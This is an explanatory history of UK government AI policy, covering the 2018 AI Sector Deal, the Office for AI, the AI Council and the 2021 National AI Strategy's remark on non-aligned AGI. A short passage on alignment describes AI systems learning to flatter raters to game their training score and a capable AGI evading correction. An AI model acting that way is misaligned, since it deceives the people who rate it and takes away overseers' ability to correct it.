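# UK government AI strategy and institutions, from the 2018 Sector Deal to the 2021 National AI Strategy

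## The departments, dates and terms needed to follow the story

In September 2021 the UK government presented Parliament with its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". The plan built on four years of work in which ministers had named AI a national priority, agreed a funding deal with industry and set up three new bodies to deal with the technology. Most of the plan concerns skills, investment, data and regulation, but on page 60 the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", the possibility that machines as capable as people might one day act against human intentions.

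Governments did not usually write about AGI this way. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020, according to Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The report's editors defined such a strategy as a document about supporting AI's development while maximising its benefits to society. They did not count mentions of AGI, so other strategies may also have discussed it. The White House had taken the opposite view to Britain's in October 2016. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described the fear of super-intelligent machines beyond human control and advised that it should have "little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies would be much the same whether or not the fear was justified.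 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on this risk, highlighted the passage in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had been just as sceptical in its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*. After discussing superintelligent machines and a world without work, it concluded that AI's real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

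Discussion of long-term risk is still rare in at least some national AI strategies. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African strategies, found that their engagement with AI safety was uneven and mostly about near-term risks.

### What AGI and alignment mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The Lords committee contrasted it with narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, sometimes better than any human, but can do little else. Spam filters and programs that read chest X-rays are narrow AI. In 2018 the committee saw "little to no progress" towards AGI. The government used the term in 2021 without defining it precisely, alongside looser phrases such as "more general AI". In a later paper on how AI might look in 2030, the UK government cautioned that a model's risks come from what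 it can do and how people use it, so a system could be dangerous well short of AGI.

An AI is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity at large, intend, and non-aligned if they don't. Alignment is difficult because developers seldom write out the behaviour they want as rules and instead train the system against a score that only approximates it. A system trained to give answers that people rate highly may learn to flatter the raters. If the system is weak, somebody notices and retrains it. The worry about non-aligned AGI is that a system at least as capable as its makers could pursue the wrong goal competently in many domains at once and evade their attempts to correct it. UK advocates called this an extreme risk, meaning it could cause harm on a global or civilisational scale, up to human extinction.

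Concerns about bias, privacy and jobs start from systems already in use. If a recruitment program marks down women, there are records to examine, and the applicants who lost out can invoke the law. Britain already had an Information Commissioner for data protection and an Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination. People worried about bias therefore tended to ask for audits, transparency and legal duties. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not yet exist, so there was no system to audit and there were no past cases to learn from, and the first serious failure might be irreversible. People worried about AGI tended to ask for technical research, close monitoring of progress and more expertise inside government.

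The boundary is not exact, because a biased recruitment program also does something its makers did not intend, and some of the same testing would help with both problems. Misuse is a different problem, since a deepfake or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid needs a person with bad intentions and a system that works as instructed. The government listed such dangers as matters for the "here and now" in the paragraph straight after the AGI sentence.

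### How the UK makes AI policy

A British government department is a ministry run by a secretary of state, who normally sits in the cabinet. Junior ministers work under the secretary of state, and permanent civil servants do most of the drafting. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) shared responsibility for AI with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). This arrangement lasted until February 2023, when the government split DCMS and gave AI to a new science and technology department (Seger, 2024, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*).

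The Office for AI was a joint unit of BEIS and DCMS. Its civil servants handled AI policy across government and served as the AI Council's secretariat. The office existed by June 2018, when it joined BEIS and DCMS in issuing *AI in the UK*, the government's reply to the Lords committee, so Seger's date of 2021 is too late. Junior ministers Sam Gyimah of BEIS and Margot James of DCMS wrote the accompanying letter, according to the UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The business and digital secretaries both signed the 2021 strategy. AI policy therefore needed agreement between ministers in both departments, and no single cabinet minister was responsible for it.

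Other bodies could advise the departments but not make decisions. The AI Council was a group of experts from industry, universities and the public sector that met quarterly. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the government's expert body on trustworthy uses of data and AI. Select committees, such as the one in the Lords, belong to Parliament rather than government. They take evidence and make recommendations, which ministers reply to but need not accept.

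Special advisers are political appointees who advise a minister. Unlike civil servants, they need not be impartial between parties, so they can argue for their minister's politics as well as for a policy. They usually leave when the minister does. The Prime Minister has a team of them in Downing Street, and some have more influence than a junior minister.

A command paper is a document that ministers formally present to Parliament. The 2021 strategy is Command Paper 525. White papers, which set out government policy and often plans for legislation, are usually command papers. Green papers come earlier and invite comment. None of these documents is a law, and none releases money. Departments get their money through spending reviews, in which the Treasury sets their budgets, often for several years at a time. If a review provides nothing for a promise, the department can fund it only from money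 it already has. A review was due on 27 October 2021, five weeks after the AI strategy. In a joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, commended the strategy and asked the government to fund its commitments in that review.

### The AI and Data Grand Challenge

The policy that led to the 2021 strategy began with Theresa May's Industrial Strategy, which the business secretary, Greg Clark, launched on 27 November 2017. A green paper earlier that year had drawn almost 2,000 responses, according to the UK government's *Government unveils Industrial Strategy to boost productivity and earning power* (2017). The Industrial Strategy had two main instruments. Sector Deals were agreements in which government and a particular industry each made commitments, and AI was among the first four industries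 to get one. Grand Challenges were broad changes in technology and society in which ministers thought Britain could lead. The four were AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility and an ageing society.

In the UK government's *Industrial Strategy White Paper*, ministers made the case for the AI challenge mainly in economic terms. They quoted an estimate that AI could add £232bn to the UK economy by 2030. They then set four priorities:

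- To make Britain a global centre for AI, they promised £45m for doctoral training, enough for at least 200 extra places a year by 2020–21.
- To raise productivity, they planned the AI Council and the Office for AI, which would start with six sectors, from cybersecurity to agricultural technology.
- To lead in the "safe and ethical" use of data and AI, they put £9m into the CDEI.
- To prepare workers, they announced £406m for maths, digital and technical skills in England, only part of it concerned with AI.

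The challenge also gained a mission to use data and AI to transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic disease by 2030, according to *The UK Industrial Strategy* by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

"Safe" in this white paper meant keeping data secure and treating the people the data described fairly. Ministers wrote that it would be irresponsible not to prepare for AI, but they meant preparing for new industries and changing jobs. The pages on the AI challenge contain nothing about AGI.

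### Timeline, 2017 to 2022

The law firm CMS's *National AI Strategy* describes "a stream of government publications" between the Grand Challenge and the 2021 strategy. Britain had four prime ministers in the five years after November 2017. The last column lists the business secretary, then the digital secretary.

| Date | Event | Prime minister | Secretaries of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2017 | Government launches the Industrial Strategy | Theresa May | Greg Clark; Karen Bradley |
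| 16 April 2018 | Lords committee publishes *AI in the UK* | May | Clark; Matt Hancock |
| April 2018 | Government and industry agree the AI Sector Deal, worth nearly £1bn | May | Clark; Hancock |
| 28 June 2018 | Government replies to the Lords committee | May | Clark; Hancock |
| 2018 | Government establishes the CDEI | May | Clark; Hancock, then Jeremy Wright |
| 2019 | Government establishes the AI Council | May | Clark; Wright |
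| 24 July 2019 | Boris Johnson replaces May | Boris Johnson | Andrea Leadsom; Nicky Morgan |
| September 2019 | Johnson speaks about AI's dangers at the United Nations | Johnson | Leadsom; Morgan |
| 2020 | Johnson's office sets up 10DS, its own data science team | Johnson | Alok Sharma; Oliver Dowden |
| Late 2020 | A second Lords committee publishes *No Room for Complacency* | Johnson | Sharma; Dowden |
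| January 2021 | AI Council's *AI Roadmap* calls for a national strategy | Johnson | Sharma, then Kwasi Kwarteng; Dowden |
| July 2021 | Dowden publishes the Plan for Digital Regulation | Johnson | Kwarteng; Dowden |
| 22 September 2021 | UK government publishes the *National AI Strategy* | Johnson | Kwarteng; Nadine Dorries |
| 27 October 2021 | Treasury announces the Spending Review | Johnson | Kwarteng; Dorries |
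| December 2021 | CDEI publishes its AI assurance roadmap | Johnson | Kwarteng; Dorries |
| June 2022 | Ministry of Defence, under Ben Wallace, publishes its AI strategy | Johnson | Kwarteng; Dorries |
| July 2022 | Government publishes its "pro-innovation" paper on regulating AI | Johnson | Kwarteng; Dorries |
| 6 September 2022 | Liz Truss replaces Johnson | Liz Truss | Jacob Rees-Mogg; Michelle Donelan |
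| 25 October 2022 | Rishi Sunak replaces Truss | Rishi Sunak | Grant Shapps; Donelan |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI, an American company, releases ChatGPT | Sunak | Shapps; Donelan |
| 18 December 2022 | UK government adds a summary of the year's achievements to the strategy's web page | Sunak | Shapps; Donelan |

Dorries had been digital secretary for only a week when the strategy came out under her signature, so nearly all the work on it took place under Dowden.

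### Four views of AI policy, and three disputes

BEIS and many of the business figures around the AI Council saw AI policy mainly as a way to grow the economy. On this view, the government should help with skills, data and investment, and keep regulation light.

The CDEI and the Lords committee put public trust first. They believed people would be slow to accept AI, with good reason, unless someone could show that it treated them fairly.

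Existential-risk researchers, a small group of academics and policy organisations centred on Oxford, Cambridge and London, wanted the state to prepare for extreme risks. Nobody could say when AGI might arrive, so they thought preparation had to start early.

Some of Johnson's advisers in Downing Street most wanted the government to fund ambitious frontier research and to build its own technical ability by employing people who could do data science.

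These four views were tendencies more than camps, and many people held two or three of them at once. All four are partly reflected in the 2021 strategy, which helps to explain why its sentence on AGI is hard to interpret. Three things about that sentence remain in dispute.

The National AI Strategy carries the names of two secretaries of state and of the Office for AI, which published it, but this does not establish who proposed the wording or who persuaded ministers to keep it.

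The government's promises included having the Office for AI coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety and risks. How much of that work happened before 2023 is harder to establish than whether a white paper came out on time.

People also disagree about whether the government meant what it said in the strategy. Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and opportunity*, suggest reading the strategy as a whole primarily as a "signalling" document. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that the strategy proposed future work on catastrophic dangers in a section near its end. But they judge that the regulatory focus stayed on bias, opaque systems and disruption to jobs, much as the Lords had recommended in 2018.

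## The case for AI as a growth industry and the 2018 Sector Deal

The growth view was the first of the four to become a full government programme, with targets, funding and a timetable. Ministers published the programme as the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018, five months after the Industrial Strategy made AI a Grand Challenge.

### The argument for growth

In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, business secretary Greg Clark, digital secretary Matt Hancock and two outside experts compared AI to Gutenberg's printing press, which they credited with "a new era of growth". In *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, issued the same day, the digital minister said AI could add 10% to GDP by 2030 "if adoption is widespread", and raise productivity by up to 30%.

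The case depended on AI being useful in almost every sector. If law firms, hospitals, farms and online grocers could all produce more with it, most of the gain would come from ordinary organisations using it, and Britain could benefit even from systems built by foreign companies. Britain also had a head start, with DeepMind in London and, by the government's count, four of the world's top ten universities. But specialists were scarce and could move abroad. "If we 'wait and see' other countries will seize the advantage", the four signatories wrote. AI firms most lacked trained people and usable data, and a government that funds universities and holds public records can help with both, so ministers had a reason to act even if they doubted they could pick winning companies.

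The deal did not name the "other countries", and neither the United States nor China appears in it as a rival. Ministers wrote of concentrating on areas where Britain could compete, a more modest aim than matching a superpower. In the House of Lords that afternoon, the Conservative Lord Holmes predicted that Germany would make smart cars and that the United States and Canada would concentrate on the internet, leaving Britain an opening in ethical AI. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th April 2018* (2018) reproduces the official record of the debate. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords AI committee, named Canada and France as the countries Britain had to keep up with.

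The deal does not mention Brexit, although it came out 22 months after the referendum. Ministers based their case on productivity, though they could easily have argued that a country leaving the European single market needed new industries of its own. Clement-Jones raised Brexit as a warning. He told the Lords that British technology firms relied heavily on skilled workers from the EU, and that DeepMind was already setting up a laboratory in Paris because of the threatened brain drain.

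The government's main measure to attract foreign talent was to double the number of "exceptional talent" visas to 2,000 a year, but AI specialists shared these with other scientists, engineers and artists. Clement-Jones wanted ministers to add machine learning to the list of shortage occupations as well. Lord Ashton, the digital department's minister in the Lords, replied that his department had to make sure the Home Office understood the need. Seven months later the Lords heard that the Home Office would keep the visa number under review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

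The economic forecasts were the weakest part of the argument. In October 2017 the government publicised a gain of £630bn, in November it quoted £232bn, and by April 2018 the figure was £200bn, or 10% of GDP, from the accounting firm PwC. The estimates may have covered different periods and measured different things, but ministers did not explain the differences. The productivity claim also narrowed. James had claimed a boost of "up to 30%" for the UK, while a year later the government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* put it at 30% "in some industries".

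Lord Giddens, a Labour peer and sociologist, told Ashton he was "deeply sceptical" of the statistics, because productivity had so far declined during the digital revolution. Ashton replied that the airline KLM had doubled the number of text-based customer inquiries it handled in a year with only 6% more agents. That is about 89% more inquiries per agent, if the agents were doing the same work as before. This is good evidence that AI can help a call centre, but Giddens was talking about whole economies, and earlier computer systems had also helped individual firms without producing the expected growth.

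### The Hall–Pesenti review

According to Trendall's *Government urged to create dedicated AI programme for public sector* (2017), the programme came from a review that Clark and Karen Bradley, Hancock's immediate predecessor, commissioned in 2017. The reviewers were Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the technology arm of the British company BenevolentAI. Their report, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (2017), covered skills, data, research and adoption. Pesenti called its 18 recommendations "deliberately specific" in the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017).

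The skills shortage was the best documented of the four problems. In 2017 only 26 British universities offered undergraduate courses in AI, and one institution told the government that it turned away 13 viable candidates for every Master's place. Big companies also had an advantage over small ones because they held much more data. The deal included most of the main proposals, some in weaker form.

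| Problem | What the review proposed | What the deal contained |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Industry-funded Masters degrees; conversion courses for graduates of other subjects | A target of 200 Masters students a year; a promise to assess the case for conversion courses |
| Data | More data for AI, including from publicly funded research; data trusts | More open public data; work with industry to explore data trusts |
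| Research | Make the Alan Turing Institute a national institute for AI | Support for the institute's plans to expand into that role |
| Adoption | Help organisations see how AI could make them more productive | Practical guidance for businesses; up to £20m for AI in services such as law and insurance |

Robotics was outside the review's scope. Lord Stevenson, speaking for Labour, said there were suggestions that the government had also discouraged the reviewers from looking at the school curriculum, and Ashton did not respond to this. The reviewers, Hall and Pesenti, were the two outside experts who signed the deal's foreword. Pesenti was by then head of AI at Facebook. Their endorsement shows that the government had kept to the review, but it is not an independent judgement of the policy.

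The University of Birmingham's *The National AI Strategy* (2021) traces the 2021 strategy back to the review and finds that most of the recommendations from the earlier reports remained unchanged.

### The five foundations

Ministers organised the deal under the Industrial Strategy's five "foundations of productivity": ideas, people, infrastructure, business environment and places. Each foundation had separate lists of commitments for government and industry.

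"Ideas" meant research and its commercial use. The government would put £93m into robots and AI for hazardous places such as nuclear sites and deep mines, with £69m from industry. It also repeated a target to raise all British research and development spending, public and private, to 2.4% of GDP by 2027. Stevenson thought this target modest because South Korea already spent more than 4%.

Under "people", the government repeated the white paper's promise of 200 extra doctoral students a year, a number Clement-Jones called "the absolute bare minimum". It also set a target of at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025. It put £100m into the training centres, and industry was to add an estimated £60m. A new Turing Fellowship would start with ten researchers.

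The infrastructure chapter listed more than £1bn for 5G and full-fibre broadband, although that money was for the whole economy. The measures closer to AI cost less. They included a £10m supercomputer at Cambridge that AI companies could use, and work on data trusts, which are legal structures in which an independent steward looks after data that several organisations want to share.

For the business environment, the government created the AI Council, the Office for AI and the CDEI. It also pointed AI firms to a £2.5bn investment fund open to innovative businesses of all kinds. Ten days earlier, the Lords committee had asked for a narrower growth fund for smaller companies with a substantial AI component, according to Public Finance's *Government 'must invest' for UK to become AI world leader* (2018).

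The chapter on places was meant to spread the industry beyond London. The government gave Tech City UK, a London-based support body for start-ups, £21m over four years to become a national network called Tech Nation. BT was investing in a £29m research centre with Ulster University in Belfast.

### How much of the money was new

Ministers described the package as worth almost £1bn. Clement-Jones saw the deal as "a packaging up for the sector" of promises from the Industrial Strategy, the review and the previous Budget, so he asked how much of the money was new. Ashton called this "a valid point" and gave the Lords a breakdown.

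| Where the money came from | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New money from government | about £300m | 32% |
| New money from industry and the sector | £303m | 32% |
| Existing budgets | £342m | 36% |
| Total | about £945m | 100% |

Ashton could fairly say that about two thirds of the money was new, but only half of that came from the government. New public money was therefore less than a third of the headline figure and less than the amount ministers had counted from existing budgets.

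The deal does not itemise the £342m. It lists £300m that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of university research, had allocated to data science and AI, and £42m from the same council for the Alan Turing Institute. Together these make exactly £342m. If they are the existing budgets, more than a third of the Sector Deal was research funding that universities could have expected anyway.

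The "new" money included £20m for AI in services and £20m for technology in government that ministers had already announced in November 2017. The industry total is also slightly overstated. Ashton included £10m from Cambridge for the supercomputer, but the deal describes that £10m as a partnership between the university and two public research councils. Another £35m of the total was a Japanese venture capital firm's plan to invest in British start-ups over five years, in blockchain and robotics as well as AI.

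Clement-Jones was largely right about the money. The best defence of the deal is that Sector Deals were meant to be packages. This one brought scattered promises together in a single list with deadlines, and a new office had the job of delivering them. It also included commitments from companies that were not in the Budget or the white paper. Clement-Jones welcomed the evidence that departments were working together, and his larger complaint was about scale.

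### What the government had delivered by 2021

The UK government reported on its own progress twice, in *AI Sector Deal* (2019), published a year after the deal, and in *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021). Both reports list successes, and several entries record announcements rather than results.

Doctoral training went roughly to plan. In February 2019 the government announced 16 centres that would train 1,000 PhD students over five years, matching the target of 200 a year. The promise of 1,000 places at any one time was harder to meet. If a doctorate takes four years, 200 new students a year make 800 at once, so the government would also have needed to count places outside the centres. None of the new students could have finished a four-year doctorate by the 2021 report.

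The fellowships received £46m, but the 2021 report does not give the number of fellows. It names 18 organisations, including DeepMind, Cisco and Welsh Water, that had paid for places on the industry-funded Masters degrees or for work placements. It does not give the number of places, so readers cannot tell from it whether the target of 200 students a year was met.

Data trusts made the least progress. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, ran three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich. The pilots covered only the first stages, deciding what a trust would be for and designing it with the people involved. Two years later, the government listed the same three pilots but no working trust.

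The 2019 report also highlighted a nearly sixfold rise in venture capital for British AI companies over five years. Most of that period came before the deal, so the deal cannot have caused most of the rise.

Conversion courses, which the deal had only promised to consider, became the biggest success, at least by the reported figures. The government funded up to 2,500 places and 1,000 scholarships, and the Office for Students, England's university regulator, commissioned an outside evaluation. Mellors-Bourne (2024), of the Careers Research and Advisory Centre, found that more than 7,600 students had enrolled on 37 courses at 28 institutions. The programme cost £13.5m, only about £1,800 per student, because most students funded themselves. More than 950 of the scholarships had gone to students from under-represented groups.

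The share of students living in the UK fell quickly, though, from 56% of the first year's intake to 14% in 2022/23. The courses could still help British employers if overseas graduates stayed, and many of those who answered a survey had found work in the UK. But only 265 of about 5,000 graduates replied, and they were surveyed two months after their courses ended.

The Office for Students' *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence* nevertheless states that the programme beat its target of delivering 2,500 graduates into the UK's AI workforce. Mellors-Bourne wrote more cautiously that the evaluation period was too short to assess that aim fully. The courses produced far more graduates than planned, but it is still uncertain how many went on to work in AI in Britain.

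### Safety and long-term risk

The Sector Deal does not mention AGI, loss of human control or any long-term risk from AI. When ministers wrote about safety, they meant the secure and ethical use of data, as in the white paper, or using robots to keep people out of dangerous workplaces. They praised DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had taught itself to beat its predecessor, as proof of British talent, but did not discuss where such progress might lead.

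Peers pressed Ashton on the dangers of AI that afternoon. Giddens said AI was "stuffed with risks", from labour markets to weaponry, and Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked about fully autonomous weapons. Ashton answered that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient for weapons and that the CDEI would advise on where other regulation was needed.

The Sector Deal's silence on human extinction is weak evidence of what individual officials believed, since an agreement between ministers and an industry would be unlikely to discuss it. The silence mattered more for the new institutions, because the Office for AI's first job was to implement the deal and the AI Council's was to oversee it, and neither job included long-term risk. The government's delivery report of May 2021, published four months before the National AI Strategy, does not mention AGI either.

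## The Office for AI and the AI Council

The Office for AI was first given the job of delivering the Sector Deal, and it later led the work on the National AI Strategy. It is slightly older than the deal. In March 2018 an MP asked what part the digital department's staff played in assessing the threat from AI, and Margot James replied that the office had a role in protecting the public as more AI applications came into use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Most of the office's work, though, was getting organisations to use AI. *Office for Artificial Intelligence*, a profile by the advertising trade body IAB UK, gives the office's mission as driving "responsible and innovative uptake".

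### A unit of two departments

The office reported to directors in both BEIS and DCMS and was accountable to both secretaries of state, as science minister George Freeman explained in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In November 2019 the directors were Gila Sacks at DCMS and Rannia Leontaridi at BEIS, according to the programme for Westminster eForum's *The UK's artificial intelligence sector* (2019). Sacks was also responsible for digital and technology policy in general, and Leontaridi for business growth.

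Sana Khareghani ran the office from day to day. She had been a software engineer and management consultant, and was a deputy director, according to CogX's *Sana Khareghani*. Deputy director is the most junior grade in the senior civil service. She was the office's first head, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana Khareghani*, and was appointed in 2018, according to *Sana Khareghani* by the speakers' agency Cyber Security Speakers. Tim Cook was acting head in December 2020, but Khareghani was back by May 2021 and led the office until after the strategy came out.

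The government does not appear to have published yearly figures for the office's staff or budget. When an MP asked Freeman for the 2022–23 budget, less than three months before that financial year began, he gave no figure and said the departments were still settling it in their business planning. Official statistics for 2020–21 do list an "Office of Artificial Intelligence 2021 Grant", but when an MP asked how effective it had been, the minister described the Sector Deal's industry-funded Masters degrees, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

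The best clue to the office's size is the attendance lists in the AI Council's minutes. Eight of its officials attended the council's December 2019 meeting (AI Council, 2019). Across seven sets of minutes, ten different officials from the office appear in 2019, twelve in 2020 and six in 2021. These are minimum figures, because the lists leave out staff who did not attend.

### What it could ask of other departments

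In January 2019 James told the Commons that the office's job was "to encourage strong dialogue" between departments and the wider public sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2019). The office could publish guidance, bring officials together and tell them where to find expertise, but it could not order a department to follow its advice, and it did not regulate companies.

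BEIS and DCMS ministers shared responsibility for AI policy for the economy, while the Government Digital Service, which answered to a Cabinet Office minister, was in charge of getting departments to use AI. Ministers set out this division in DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), arguing that sharing responsibility across government would spread the benefits.

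The arrangement was unclear even to one of the ministers responsible for it. In October 2020 two ministers, Amanda Solloway of BEIS and Caroline Dinenage of DCMS, gave evidence to peers who were following up the Lords' 2018 report. Solloway said she had asked for a grid of responsibilities because she was "not quite sure where everything sat", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). But Lorna Gratton, who had succeeded Sacks as the DCMS director, said the office had become a focal point that let colleagues across government "know where to go".

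The peers asked whether Britain should have a dedicated minister for AI. Dinenage thought not, because other departments might lose interest if one owned the subject. She said that when she was a health minister, her department first drafted a strategy for carers without considering children who were carers or carers who depended on benefits. Ministers from seven departments eventually signed it. Lord Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister that he had heard.

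But the carers strategy was a single document that seven ministers had agreed to sign, whereas the Office for AI, headed by a deputy director, needed other departments to cooperate year after year. Dinenage also said the arrangement would work as long as everyone got on, "which luckily Amanda and I do". Freeman had replaced Amanda Solloway by January 2022.

### Guidance, procurement and data trusts

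The office had the most influence when another body could put its advice into practice. In 2019 it worked with the Government Digital Service on a guide to using AI in the public sector. The Alan Turing Institute wrote the part on ethics and safety. Solloway (2020), in a letter to the Lords, called this part the government's official framework for responsible AI in public services. It had three levels: broad values to help officials think about a project's effects, practical principles for designing the project, and a process for checking that the team had followed them.

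"Safety" here meant the safe design and use of the public sector's own systems. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, for example, used AI to look for garages committing fraud in annual vehicle tests. Its system grouped garages by patterns in three months of test data, combined the results with their disciplinary records, and gave every garage in Great Britain a risk score. An ethics guide could help a team like this check whether its scores were fair and whether staff could explain them.

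Solloway called the guide the world's first of its kind and pointed out that the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics, had made the guide's values and principles central to a review. The Ministry of Justice was also working with the Turing Institute to adapt the guide to criminal justice. This is decent evidence of influence, but it comes from a minister defending her department's record and does not show how many projects the guide changed.

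The procurement guidelines were a way to influence AI through government spending. The office sent an official to the World Economic Forum's technology centre in San Francisco to help write them, then adapted them for Britain and published them in June 2020. They were meant to help departments buy AI faster while keeping the public comfortable with how the systems made decisions. The Crown Commercial Service, which arranges contracts for public bodies, put them into practice and opened an online marketplace for AI that autumn.

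Clement-Jones asked whether the government needed better ways to make departments comply with the procurement guidelines and its data ethics framework. Gratton replied that both were fairly new and that "it remains to be seen what level of compliance we get". An earlier witness had told the peers that local councils were not hearing about the AI marketplace, which Gratton found "slightly disappointing".

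The office and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funded the Open Data Institute's three data trust pilots. The project's lawyers concluded that trust law was not a suitable basis for a data trust. They recommended contracts or a company structure instead, and thought a company would more likely suit a trust whose membership and purpose would change. By October 2020 Dinenage was happy for the Open Data Institute to take the work forward. The AI Council's data group continued separately with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and their joint report explored three legal ways to look after shared data.

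Progress on skills was slow at first. By August 2020 the office and the Institute of Coding, a group of universities and employers, had helped create just over 70 industry-funded Masters places, Solloway wrote. The first students had started almost a year earlier, and the Sector Deal's target was 200 a year. The office also commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to study skills shortages and diversity in the AI labour market. Khareghani's office presented this research to the AI Council in May 2021, while preparing the national strategy (AI Council, 2021).

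### Who sat on the AI Council

Hall and Pesenti recommended an AI Council in 2017. The government first chose the Council's chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, an online platform that put companies in touch with AI experts. It announced her appointment in *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, along with that of Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, as an adviser to the office. The government announced the other members on 16 May 2019. Its *Leading experts appointed to AI Council* lists all 22 members, including Goldstaub, with their posts.

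| Background | Members in May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | Tabitha Goldstaub (CognitionX), Alice Bentinck (Entrepreneur First), Chris Bishop (Microsoft), Ann Cairns (Mastercard), Paul Clarke (Ocado), Priya Lakhani (CENTURY Tech), Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Marc Warner (Faculty) |
| Universities | Pete Burnap (Cardiff), Wendy Hall (Southampton), Nick Jennings (Imperial), David Lane (Edinburgh), Neil Lawrence (Sheffield, and also Amazon), Máire O'Neill (Queen's Belfast) |
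| Public services and research bodies | Claire Craig (Royal Society), Rachel Dunscombe (NHS Digital Academy), Patricia Hodgson (CDEI), Adrian Smith (Alan Turing Institute), Mark Walport (UKRI), Alice Webb (BBC) |
| Philanthropy and AI for social purposes | Kriti Sharma (AI for Good), Martin Tisné (Luminate) |

The list suits a body meant to increase the use of AI. It covers retail, finance, health and education, and includes professors from universities in all four nations of the UK. No member came from a trade union, a consumer group or the existential-risk research centres at Oxford and Cambridge. Suleyman's company, DeepMind, had set out to build AGI, but he sent apologies to all three meetings held while he was a member. Nobody from DeepMind attended until Lila Ibrahim, another executive, joined in 2021.

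Members of the AI Council were unpaid and spoke for themselves, not their employers. According to the Council's terms of reference, they could serve for up to three years at a time and would give about two days a quarter. Departments had to respond to the Council's recommendations at its next meeting. The Council's duties included horizon scanning for new AI technologies and their effects, which in principle left room to discuss AGI.

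### What the Council discussed

The Council was supposed to meet every quarter, but an election and then the pandemic disrupted its first year. Solloway told the Lords in August 2020 that it had met once formally and once informally, although her letter also mentions a meeting in March 2020. The table shows attendance at seven meetings up to the month the strategy was published.

| Meeting | Members present | Office for AI officials | Ministers |
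|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2019 | 16 of 22 | 6 | Matt Warman (DCMS) |
| 5 December 2019 | 13 of 22 | 8 | None |
| 9 March 2020 | 15 of 22 | 8 | Caroline Dinenage (DCMS), Amanda Solloway (BEIS) |
| 17 September 2020 | 18 of 20 | 4 | John Whittingdale (DCMS) |
| 3 December 2020 | 16 of 20 | 6 | Alok Sharma (BEIS) |
| 18 May 2021 | 19 of 21 | 6 | None |
| 9 September 2021 | 16 of 21 | 6 | None |

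At its first meeting, the AI Council (2019) chose three themes: data, skills, and public perceptions of AI. Health linked the three, mainly because the government wanted help with it. Members hoped to move public discussion "away from the extremes" and towards a balanced account of what AI could and could not do. More than 500 people and organisations answered a call to join working groups on these themes. Officials could only listen at the December meeting because of the general election.

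In March 2020 the AI Council (2020) discussed Britain's overall approach to AI. Members wanted a strong government vision, funding to support it and agreement across departments. Covid-19 then halted the working groups, and the Council turned to helping with the pandemic, partly by telling the government what AI start-ups urgently needed.

Security came up more often after that. In September 2020 officials presented the Council with a method for judging the risks of collaborating on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and Goldstaub proposed a security sub-group (AI Council, 2020). In December members discussed a bill that would let the government examine investments in sensitive industries (AI Council, 2020). They also heard from Logan Graham of 10DS, the Prime Minister's data science team, and discussed the importance of long-term thinking.

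None of the seven sets of minutes mentions AGI, alignment or human extinction. The minutes are short summaries, so members may have raised these subjects without it being recorded. They also do not attribute remarks to individuals, so they are limited evidence of who proposed the strategy's wording.

### The AI Roadmap

The AI Council began work on its most important publication, the *AI Roadmap*, in June 2020, according to its own slides (AI Council, *AI Roadmap*, 2021). Members of the AI community took part in more than 50 meetings. The *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, makes 16 recommendations and reflects the views of Council members and over 100 outside experts.

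| Theme | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Research, development and innovation | 1. Increase public investment in AI and attract talent from around the world. 2. Make the Alan Turing Institute truly national, with secure long-term funding. 3. Use AI in "moonshots", ambitious programmes with a high risk of failure, and use moonshots to advance AI. |
| Skills and diversity | 4. Commit to ten years of advanced AI training. 5. Track diversity closely and use the data to guide investment. 6. Teach everyone the basics of AI and data. |
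| Data, infrastructure and public trust | 7. Make it easier to get data for AI. 8. Lead on standards for governing data. 9. Let the public scrutinise automated decisions. 10. Choose Britain's position among the major AI nations carefully. |
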